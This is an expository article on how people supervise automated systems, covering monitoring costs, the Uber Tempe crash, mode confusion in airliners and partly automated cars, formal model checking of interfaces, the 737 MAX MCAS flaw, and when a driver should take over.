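A later experiment that Wickens reports comes closer to a fair test. In it, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. After a long run without errors, the aid told them to send one aircraft into the path of another. They resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the aid was right, though the drop was much smaller for those who had an extra display of the aircraft's heights. A first failure can therefore worsen the performance of experienced people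 too, but the experiment does not show that a higher degree of automation makes the failure worse, because it did not include a failure of a simpler aid.

### Complacency or good sense?

Investigators often describe a missed failure as complacency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses the term in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The report defines complacency as a fall in performance that results from "less-than-adequate monitoring", citing Moray and Inagaki (2000) and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010). It also quotes a NASA definition, which refers to an "unjustified assumption" that all is well. Both definitions need a standard, because investigators can't judge monitoring inadequate without knowing how much would have been adequate.

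A simple model can supply one. Suppose a supervisor checks a machine every T minutes and does other useful work in between. Each check costs k, the value of the work it interrupts. Failures arrive at a rate of r per minute, and each costs L for every minute that it goes undetected. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts for half the interval, T/2. The average cost per minute is then:

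cost = k/T + rLT/2

The first term falls as checks become less frequent, and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2k/(rL))

If k is 1, r is 0.01 and L is 50, the best interval is two minutes. If failures become 100 times rarer, it rises to 20 minutes. The interval grows only tenfold because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate.

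A supervisor who follows this rule will discover a failure of the better machine after ten minutes on average, compared with one minute for the worse machine. The average cost is still lower with the better machine, at 0.1 per minute instead of 1, and checking it every two minutes would raise that to about 0.5. People who allocate their attention sensibly will therefore respond later to the failures of a more reliable machine. An investigator who looked only at the failure might mistake this for complacency, which a slow response does not prove unless the person was also checking less often than the risks justified.

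By this standard, participants in the robotic-arm experiment had good reason to relax, because they had seen hours of perfect performance. Wickens uses a related model to predict where people look. People look at a place more if they expect something to happen there (roughly r) and if what happens matters to their task (roughly L), and less if looking there takes effort (roughly k). His model also includes salience, or how much something stands out, which is not part of the calculation of the best interval. People may therefore neglect an inconspicuous display at the edge of their view even when they know it is important.

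The sampling model makes looking away seem more reasonable than it often is, partly because it assumes the supervisor knows the failure rate. In the second example, failures happen about once every 167 hours. Someone who has watched for 20 hours without seeing one cannot tell whether that rate is right. Even if failures were ten times as common, they would have a 30% chance of seeing none in that time.

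A mistake may also harm someone other than the person who decides when to look. A driver who reads a message benefits from it, while a pedestrian bears part of the risk. If the driver leaves the pedestrian's risk out of L, the interval between looks will be too long.

On the road, the loss does not grow steadily with each minute. A driver may have only two seconds to start braking for a hazard, and one who glances up briefly once every five seconds would miss that window 60% of the time. The model also covers only when to look, not how much evidence should persuade a person to step in.

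### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The system was designed to drive a mapped route by itself, but Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. Operators were supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

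The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
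|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at about 70 km/h | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 1.2 | System registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | System sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently | Looking at the road |
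| 0.02 | Travelling at 63 km/h | Turns the wheel |

The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. The engineers were counting on the operator to act during the delay and when hard braking could not prevent the collision.

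The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time. The operator, whose last look down had lasted five seconds, had about one second.

The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and the sampling model supports that judgement. If she had looked up, she would have missed only part of a television show, and watching the road was her main job. The system was experimental, so Uber expected it to fail at times, and a failure could kill someone. She may have come to expect otherwise after completing the same route 73 times with the system driving. Even so, no plausible estimate of the failure rate would justify looking away for 26.5 seconds, as she had done earlier that evening on the same stretch of road.

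The NTSB concluded that the operator's failure to monitor was the probable cause, but that Uber had made such a failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, the company had removed the second person from its test cars. That person had recorded events on a laptop and could also have spotted hazards or reminded the driver to watch. The remaining operator also had to record events, using a tablet.

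Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them.

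Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

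## How people lose track of the active mode

The operator in Tempe lost track of the automated system while looking at a phone, but people can also lose track of one while watching it closely, if they are mistaken about which mode is active or what that mode does.

Sarter and Woods explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) that research on mode errors began with simple devices like word processors. A word processor changes mode only when its user presses a key, so a mode error there is a wrong action. But a flight computer can change mode on its own, so a pilot can also make a mode error by failing to act. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argue that this autonomy and the growing number of modes created new kinds of mode problem.

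They studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which pilots can use in two main ways. Pilots can dial a heading, speed or altitude into one panel, and the autopilot flies to it. They can also use a separate keyboard and screen to program a whole route, including the descent, for the computer to follow. The panel offers an intermediate level of automation, and the programmed route offers a high level. Together, the two methods give pilots at least five ways to change altitude.

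### Four causes of mode confusion

Sarter and Woods asked 887 pilots at one airline about times when the aircraft's automation had surprised them, and 135 replied. These pilots had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average, yet 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. The survey and the researchers' other work suggest four causes of mode confusion.

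Sometimes the system changes mode without a command. If a pilot sets too steep a climb, for example, the airspeed falls and the system switches from holding the rate of climb to protecting the airspeed. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though nobody has touched the controls. The survey produced 28 reports of uncommanded changes.

A display may also make a mode change too hard to notice. Flight decks show modes with small text labels, and one pilot quoted in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) said that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". The paper reports that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from these labels.

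In other cases the pilot knows which mode is active but misunderstands its logic. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control stopped their climb at 29,000. They did not correct the cruising altitude in the computer, and when they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. Pilots made 38 reports about the logic of programmed climbs and descents, and many said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated.

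Finally, the same input can mean different things in different modes. On one airliner, pilots use the same display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent. An entry for 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as one for 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who has not checked the mode may command the wrong descent.

These causes can combine to produce an automation surprise, in which the system does something its user did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction and gives weak feedback, and its user has gaps in their understanding. The surprise comes some time after the misunderstanding, perhaps when an aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and this delay uses up time the crew may need to recover.

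### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods next tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for their airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six had almost finished training on it. Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor playing both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the trip around situations that tested mode awareness, and asked questions during quiet stretches.

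Fewer than 30% of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 70% showed deficiencies on each of seven less familiar problems, including aborting a takeoff at 40 knots.

Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers towards takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. From 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. In one study, researchers asked pilots just before takeoff how they would abort at 40 knots. Only four said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle, and one of them did not know why this was necessary. Sixteen described pulling the levers back, reversing the thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. When the researchers raised it, three realised that they had missed a step, and two suggested holding the levers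 back by hand.

The other six problems gave similar results.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict the two main mode labels during takeoff | 5 of 20 expected both, 12 expected one and 3 neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the height, and 8 knew only that it depends on height |
| Switch off the automatic approach mode late in the approach | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none, and 14 suggested at least one that would not work |
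| Explain how the computer controls speed in its two types of programmed descent | 9 could explain one type and 8 the other |
| Say where each type of descent ends | 12 knew for one type and 9 for the other |
| Explain the effects of losing the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway | 54% could do so for a loss at about 3,000 feet, and 15% for a loss below 1,500 feet |

The approach mode matters in an emergency. If air traffic control orders an immediate turn to avoid a collision, the pilot has no time to try a method that fails.

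When the researchers cut off the signal, the guidance symbols disappeared from the main display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the change, although they were looking straight at the main display. The researchers did not time them precisely.

During the aborted takeoff, three pilots did not apply what they knew about the autothrottle's modes, although they could describe the modes correctly afterwards. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. They also suspect that pilots overestimate how well they understand the system, because the experiment exposed more problems, and more serious ones, than surveys had. One participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

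Many of these results come from asking pilots questions, so they measure pilots' knowledge more directly than their behavior. In a real aborted takeoff, a pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them move and hold them back, though Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who did not understand the autothrottle would foresee the need to do so. A wrong answer before takeoff is still weaker evidence of danger than a failure to notice the lost signal in flight.

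### Moving between levels

In these studies, pilots had trouble both when they returned to manual flight, as might be expected, and when they moved from one level of automation to another without touching the manual controls.

For example, air traffic control might ask a pilot for an unexpected change of heading during a programmed descent. The pilot dials the new heading into the panel and later wants to resume the descent. Pilots in the survey were unsure whether switching the programmed descent back on would return them to the planned path. They also found it hard to keep track of which targets were active, because the panel and the computer each hold separate targets. An altitude set on the panel can override the programmed one, so the aircraft will not start its programmed descent until the pilot has selected a lower altitude on the panel.

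In the simulator, pilots entered new targets 11 times without switching on the mode that would use them. In four of these cases, the pilot had started the manoeuvre with a panel mode, programmed the new targets into the computer, and then forgotten to switch modes. Five of the six trainees made this error, nine times in total, and two of the 14 experienced pilots made it once each. The layout may have contributed, since pilots enter route data on the keyboard but switch on the mode at the panel.

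In an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of 14 experienced pilots reprogrammed the computer, while five of six trainees used the panel. The experienced pilots said they had time to reprogram, and that switching to another descent mode and back would make it harder to keep track of modes and targets. At low altitude, where time was short, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the panel to join a new course.

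Switching between levels of automation can be harder to follow than returning fully to manual control because part of the system stays on. A pilot who changes from one automatic mode to another has to work out which functions have changed and which targets still apply, while a pilot who disconnects everything knows that the aircraft will respond only to their own inputs. Sarter and Woods did not compare error rates for the two kinds of transition, so their results do not show which is more dangerous.

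### The Bangalore crash

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, in India. Sarter and Woods, citing an *Aviation Week & Space Technology* article on data from the investigation, explain that the pilot had put the aircraft into a mode called open descent without realising it. In this mode the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the chosen speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch, so the aircraft could maintain its speed only by descending too fast. The mode also ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route.

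A pilot could enter open descent in three ways:

- by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob
- by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called "expedite"
- by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, within 200 feet of its previous target.

The last of these contributed to the crash. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to its previous target. A pilot unaware of this would not expect the new altitude to change the mode, and so would have little reason to check the labels. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

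All four causes of mode confusion may have played a part. The same selection had a different effect within 200 feet of the target, the mode changed without the pilot asking for it, the label did not attract attention, and the pilot probably misunderstood the logic. Analysts can look for hidden routes into a mode by mapping a system's states before anyone flies it. It is harder to establish what the pilot believed, which here is inferred from the inputs and the late reaction.

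### Cars with more than one level

Drivers can lose track of modes too, although cars have fewer modes than airliners. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg in a Volvo that offered manual driving, Level 2 and what appeared to be Level 3. The Level 2 system was real and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. At Level 3, participants could let go of the wheel while a person hidden in the back seat drove.

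The researchers explained both systems before the drivers set off. Each drive lasted about 45 minutes, and drivers said what they were thinking as they went. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the car's display for a different design.

| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
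| Taking hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Keeping hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Not knowing the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

The study's text attributes the 19 attempts to four drivers, but its results table lists 15 drivers. Four is more plausible, because a second analysis of the drives found only five drivers who made any error of this general type.

Drivers who accidentally switched off Level 2 did so by pressing the brake or the accelerator. They eventually noticed that the system was off but did not understand why, and some made the same mistake again. The three drivers who lost track of the mode after a takeover request all did so at their first request. Two of them had been using Level 2 before Level 3 and expected the car to return to Level 2, but it switched to manual. In a real car, a driver who expected this might leave the steering to a system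 that was no longer on.

These problems may come from having several levels in one car. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, in which drivers made more mode errors when the car alternated between partial and conditional automation than when it offered only partial automation. This is better evidence about moving between levels than the Gothenburg drives, which had no group with a single level. Kim and colleagues also cite a road study by Wilson and colleagues (2020), in which drivers often noticed from the car's speed, not its display, that cruise control had switched on or off. Some missed an accidental switch-off even though the car also made a sound. Woods and Sarter had found much the same with airline crews.

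### Who has control after the driver steps in?

Some confusion arises because drivers are wrong about what a simple action, such as braking, will do. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) asked 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, who would mainly control the steering, speed and distance after various actions. The table shows the percentage who thought the driver would.

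| What happens | Steering, Level 2 | Speed, Level 2 | Steering, Level 3 | Speed, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 77% | 87% | 52% | 83% |
| Driver turns the wheel | 94% | 46% | 85% | 43% |
| Driver accelerates | 44% | 86% | 41% | 82% |
| Car issues a takeover request | Not asked | Not asked | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Most people expected to take over whichever function they had just used, but they disagreed about the others. For instance, nearly half thought that a driver who turns the wheel would also have to control the speed. In the nine Level 2 cars whose manuals the researchers checked, the car continues to control speed and distance when the driver steers, but only five switch off the steering assistance. A driver who changes cars may therefore find that the same action leaves different functions running.

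The survey measured expectations, not errors on the road. It described no particular car, and its question about who "mainly" controls the steering is hard to answer for a system that only assists. But it helps explain one problem in Gothenburg. When asked how they would take over after a request, 73% of respondents chose putting their hands on the wheel, 55% pressing the brake, and only 34% pressing a button. The Gothenburg car required a long press on two buttons. Two drivers there thought a takeover request was a warning about how they held the wheel, so they adjusted their grip, which would have been the right response to a hands-off warning at Level 2.

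### Would a better display help?

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, reanalysed the Gothenburg drives to find out why drivers made errors. They had designed one of the two displays to make the driver's responsibilities clearer, but drivers made errors with both. The researchers counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight drivers, ten with the older display and 15 with the redesigned one. They also counted 37 wrong or unnecessary actions, 19 with the older display and 18 with the redesigned one.

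Novakazi and colleagues traced 24 of the 25 cases of mode confusion to a misunderstanding of what each system was for. Many of the drivers' wrong actions came from experience with their own cars or from reports about other automated vehicles. One driver, for example, had read that such systems worked well in cities and wanted to use Level 3 there, although the researchers had explained where it would work.

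Drivers still made errors with the improved display, but this is weak evidence that displays make little difference. The researchers did not set out to compare the two designs, and with so few drivers, one person who repeated a mistake could change the totals. Some errors did vary with the display. Drivers tried to start Level 3 in the wrong place 16 times with one design and three times with the other, though Kim and colleagues attribute this to trial and error. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 less often with the older display's large picture of a hand on the wheel than with the new display's small icon.

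### Inferring belief from behaviour

Most of these counts are based on what drivers did, but Plum and Shi (2025) argue in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that behaviour alone is not enough to tell which mode a person believes is active. In their example, a driver who answers a text message while using a Level 2 system may believe that the car is at Level 3, or may know that it is at Level 2 and decide to text anyway. Only the first case is mode confusion. A clearer mode display would probably not stop a driver who is knowingly misusing the system.

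A driver who mistakenly believes that the car is at Level 3 may keep both hands on the wheel out of habit, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the driver knows which mode is active.

Suppose 100 drivers are using Level 2 and ten of them think it is Level 3. Eight of those ten take their hands off the wheel. Nine of the 90 who know the correct mode also do so, because they are tired or want to test the system. An observer who treats every hands-off driver as confused will count 17 cases. Nine of those 17 drivers know the correct mode, and the count misses the two confused drivers who keep their hands on the wheel.

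This objection weakens the Gothenburg counts considerably. Of the 26 cases that Kim and colleagues classify as mode confusion, 23 concern where drivers had their hands. The researchers suggest other explanations. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, drivers kept their hands hovering near the wheel, apparently to test the system. Drivers who held the wheel at Level 3 may not have trusted the system. The three cases after a takeover request are more convincing, because the drivers said they were unsure of the mode. Novakazi and colleagues also used drivers' comments and interviews to interpret what they saw, which makes their classification more reliable than one based on video alone.

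Plum and Shi also distinguish knowing what a system's modes do from knowing which one is active now. The survey of drivers and the questions pilots answered about the aborted takeoff mainly tested whether people knew what the modes do. Neither shows how often people misidentify the active mode while flying or driving.

There is no standard test of mode awareness, and each method has drawbacks. Researchers can pause a simulation and ask what is happening, but Sarter and Woods point out that asking pilots about the mode alerts them that it matters. People's ratings of their own awareness are unreliable, since someone who has misread the situation may not know it. Sarter and Woods preferred to stage events that an aware pilot would respond to, then ask why the pilot had or had not responded. Plum and Shi likewise recommend combining several measures to rule out other explanations. Until researchers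 do this with larger groups of drivers, the true rate of mode confusion in cars could be higher or lower than the counts of hands on and off the wheel suggest.

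## Finding mode problems in a system's logic

Confused users are hard to count because researchers have to infer what people believe. But some mode confusion follows from the design itself, and an analyst can find it before anyone uses the system by listing what the machine can do and comparing that with what it shows its users.

The usual tool is a state diagram. A state is a condition the machine can be in, and a transition is a move from one state to another, set off by an event such as a button press. Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, use the example of a reading lamp with two states, on and off. If the lamp stays dark when someone presses the switch, it may be unplugged or have a dead bulb. These are different conditions, but they look the same to the user.

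### The cruise control that came back on

Andre and Degani analyse an incident that happened to Degani while he was driving on a highway one rainy night. Traffic was slow, so he set the cruise control to 40 mph. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he overrode the system by pressing the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had no indicator to remind him.

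The exit ramp ran downhill, then climbed to a curve and a busy junction. Degani took his foot off the accelerator, meaning to coast down and take the curve slowly. The car slowed as he expected to just below 40 mph, when the cruise control took over the speed again with a jolt. He lost control and the car sped into the junction, which happened to be empty.

Andre and Degani divide the system into five states, each combining what the machine does with what the driver does. The state names here are shorthand for their descriptions.

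| State | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | How the car gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Driver | Driver switches the system off |
| Ready | On, with no speed set | Driver | Driver switches the system on |
| Stored | On, with a speed in memory | Driver | Driver brakes while the system is engaged |
| Overridden | Engaged, but not controlling the speed | Driver | Driver presses the accelerator while the system is active |
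| Active | Engaged and controlling the speed | Machine | Driver presses "set speed" or "resume", or an overridden car slows to the set speed |

The driver causes every transition except one. If the driver overrides the system and then releases the accelerator, the system becomes active by itself when the car slows to the set speed.

Suppose a driver knows this diagram perfectly and is travelling at 60 mph with a foot on the accelerator. The system could be ready or overridden. When the driver lifts off, the car will slow to 40 mph and stay there if the system is overridden, but will keep slowing if it is ready. The controls are in the same positions in both states, so the driver cannot tell from them which will happen.

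A driver with a good memory could work out the system's state, but Andre and Degani hold that a display should make this unnecessary. Degani would have had to remember a button press from more than ten minutes earlier. Better training in how the system works would not have helped, because he already understood it and had only lost track of its state.

### A test for the interface

The general test is to look for two states that seem the same to the user. The interface is inadequate if the same event makes the system behave differently in each state and the difference matters to the user's task.

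In symbols, let D(s) be everything the user can perceive about state s, and let B(s, e) be the behaviour that follows event e in that state. The interface fails if there are two states, s and t, and an event e for which:

D(s) = D(t) but B(s, e) ≠ B(t, e)

In Degani's car, s is "ready", t is "overridden" and e is the release of the accelerator. A universal remote control can fail in the same way. Its mute button silences the television in one mode and does nothing in another, and the remote doesn't indicate which mode is active.

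States can look alike without causing trouble. Whether the cruise control is ready or has a speed stored, the car keeps slowing after the driver lifts off the accelerator, so a driver who wants to coast does not need to tell these states apart. But a driver who wants to use the "resume" button does need to, because it speeds the car up only if a speed is stored.

The analyst also has to decide which differences matter to the user. A driver approaching a junction needs to know whether the car will keep slowing, but not how the system adjusts the throttle. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani propose a formal procedure that generates interfaces and user manuals instead of only checking existing ones. The procedure covers what information the user needs, but not the graphic design.

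### A touch on the wheel at Level 3

The test also applies to a car with several levels of automation. In a hypothetical Level 3 car, pushing on the steering wheel restores whichever mode was on before. A driver who had been using Level 2 gets Level 2 back, while one who had been driving by hand gets manual control. If the screen shows the same Level 3 symbol before the push in both cases, the interface fails, because the same push can leave the car steering itself or relying entirely on its driver.

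The interface may fail again after the push. If the only change on the screen is that the Level 3 symbol disappears, Level 2 and manual driving look the same. A driver who then relaxes their grip before a bend will stay in lane in Level 2 but may leave it in manual driving.

The lane-keeping regulation from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) removes this ambiguity. Once the Level 3 system switches off, the driver is always the one driving, and the car may not automatically start any other function that continuously steers or controls the speed. It may still fade out some steering support, and emergency functions stay on.

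In *UN R157* (2020), CLEPA and OICA, the trade associations for suppliers and carmakers, proposed allowing such functions to start automatically, but the 2023 text of the regulation keeps the ban. The question has also come up in work on broader rules, where UNECE's *ADS* (2026) includes transitions from automated driving to driver assistance in a list of topics from May 2026. The following month, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

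The lane-keeping regulation makes it easier to predict what follows a switch-off, but not whether a given push will cause one. To prevent accidental switch-offs, the push must exceed a certain force and last a certain time. These thresholds must vary with factors that include whether the car classifies the driver as attentive, based on gaze or head movement, so the same push may switch the system off on one occasion and not on another. The regulation does not list this classification among the things the car must display, so a car could comply and still fail the test.

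The rule for braking is easier for the driver to keep track of. Firm braking switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel, and triggers a takeover request if not. The result again depends on the situation, but drivers can feel whether their hands are on the wheel.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Barshi and colleagues found the same kind of fault in the original 737 MAX. On a 737, an electric motor can tilt the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose up or down. Pilots can run this motor with thumb switches, and several automatic functions can run it too. On the previous model, the 737NG, a pilot could stop a nose-down movement by pulling back on the control column, no matter what had started the motor.

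The MAX had a new automatic function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft came close to a stall in manual flight. Pilots would probably be pulling back at that moment, which would have stopped the motor, so the designers disabled the cut-off whenever MCAS was pushing the nose down. Pulling back still stopped a nose-down movement that the autopilot had started, but not one from MCAS, and no display showed which was responsible, so a pilot could not predict what pulling back would do.

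The original MCAS could also repeat its command any number of times, with a five-second pause between commands. The stabiliser could eventually move so far that the pilots were not strong enough to counter it. Crews failed to overcome MCAS in two fatal crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The revised version allows only one command.

Barshi and colleagues knew from hindsight which part of the aircraft to examine, but their diagram uses only the logic of the design, so an engineer could have drawn it before the aircraft entered service. They also compared it with a diagram of the 737NG, which represented the beliefs of a pilot moving to the new model. Such a pilot would expect pulling back to stop the motor every time.

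### Searching every sequence of events

People can compare small diagrams by eye, but larger ones need formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for describing and checking designs. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the system as one state machine and the user's understanding of it as another. In a process called model checking, a program runs the two together through every possible sequence of events. If they ever diverge, it prints the sequence that led there.

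Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function meant to make the aircraft level off there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that carries out the levelling-off, and disarmed altitude capture.

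A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, but with capture disarmed it no longer had an altitude to stop at. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and then levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby modelled the autopilot with two variables, its vertical mode and whether capture was armed. His imaginary pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The program had to check that this pilot expected the aircraft to level off exactly when the autopilot was set to do so. It found a counterexample in 0.24 seconds:

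1. The pilot arms altitude capture.
2. The aircraft nears the altitude, and the autopilot starts to level off and disarms capture.
3. The pilot selects a rate of climb, still expecting the aircraft to level off, but it will keep climbing.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby checked the repaired design and found a new mismatch. If the pilot pressed "altitude hold" during the climb, the autopilot would disarm capture while the pilot believed it was still armed.

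He undid that part of the repair, and the program found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture would expect the aircraft to keep climbing, but if it had already begun to level off, it would keep leveling off. After one more change, the program searched all seven states the model could reach and found no mismatch.

In the first result, Rushby only rediscovered a problem that had already occurred in a simulator, and he does not claim that his model accurately copies the real autopilot. The mismatches in the repaired design are better evidence that the method can predict problems, because he found them without watching a pilot use the design. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a larger study with similar results. A team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance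 system and found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and missing feedback about the current mode.

In the MD-88 case, a small window on the display went from "ALT" to blank when the autopilot disarmed capture. A pilot who noticed this and understood the logic could have predicted what would happen, so the interface test alone might not have caught the problem, but the comparison with a pilot's beliefs did. The interface test finds cases like Degani's, in which even a perfect understanding of the logic is not enough.

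### What the search can miss

Rushby has to assume what the pilot believes, because nobody can observe a pilot's understanding directly. He suggests basing this user model on training materials or on what experts consider plausible. A mismatch between the model and the system shows that a pilot with those beliefs would be surprised, but not how many pilots hold them. If the program finds no mismatch, a pilot with different beliefs might still be surprised.

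People may also fail to notice what a display shows. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which 30–40% of mode changes went undetected, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one. Rushby can model a forgetful pilot by having the program flip the pilot's belief at arbitrary moments, but he acknowledges that his method does not cover excessive demands on attention. Other studies use fuller models. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) includes the person's task and surroundings, and *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with simulation.

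Each independent on/off variable added to a model doubles the number of possible states to search, so 20 variables give about a million states and 40 give about a trillion. In 2002 Rushby considered it routine to search tens of millions of states one by one. He considered it often possible to cover far more with symbolic methods, which handle many states at once. Exact speeds and altitudes would still add too many states, so he recorded only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude.

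Allowing impossible sequences in a model is safer than leaving out part of the system's logic. Rushby's model, for example, allows an aircraft to reach an altitude before getting near it. This can produce false alarms, but it does not hide a mismatch that the real sequences would produce. Missing logic can hide a mismatch, as in a model of the 737 MAX that omitted the exception for MCAS and so showed the column stopping the motor every time.

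Learned components are harder to model because engineers train them on examples instead of writing out their states and transitions. Suppose a Level 3 car uses a neural network to determine from camera images when to issue a takeover request. An analyst can treat the request as an event that may occur at any moment and check the ordinary mode logic around it. This would show whether a request could leave the driver unsure who is steering, but not which roads or weather would trigger one. If a network also controls steering and braking, the car may behave differently on two similar-looking roads without any mode change that an analyst could put in a diagram.

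## Deciding whether to step in

When nobody can map in advance where a driving system will go wrong, the driver has to judge it on the spot. Suppose the car approaching the roadworks has not detected them, so it holds its speed and issues no takeover request. A driver who happens to look up sees cones in the distance and has to decide whether the car will cope. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, call it a silent failure when the system misses a hazard and gives no warning. They point out that most research has focused on takeover requests and neglected how to support drivers through silent failures.

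### A threshold for stepping in

The driver can err by leaving a failing machine in control or by taking over from one that would not have failed. To weigh these mistakes, let p be the chance that the machine will fail here and M the loss from a missed failure. F is the loss from a needless intervention, such as braking in front of a lorry. S is the loss from switching, which applies every time the driver steps in and includes the effort of taking over and any after-effects.

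Leaving the machine alone costs pM on average. Stepping in costs S, plus F if the machine would have coped, which has a probability of 1 − p. The driver should therefore step in when:

pM > S + (1 − p)F

which rearranges to:

p > (S + F)/(M + F)

If M is 100, F is 1 and S is 1, the threshold is 2/101, or about 2%. Raising S to 9 raises the threshold to 10/101, or about 10%. With these values, a driver facing a 5% risk of failure should step in if taking over is easy (S = 1), but may reasonably leave the machine alone if taking over is awkward (S = 9). The values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured M, F and S for a real car.

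*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies the same kind of expected-value reasoning to a designer's choice of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer needs to know how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, and how likely a failure is.

In the following invented example, a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing.

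| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Average cost if 1 case in 1,000 is a failure | Average cost if 1 case in 100 is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Machine | 2% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

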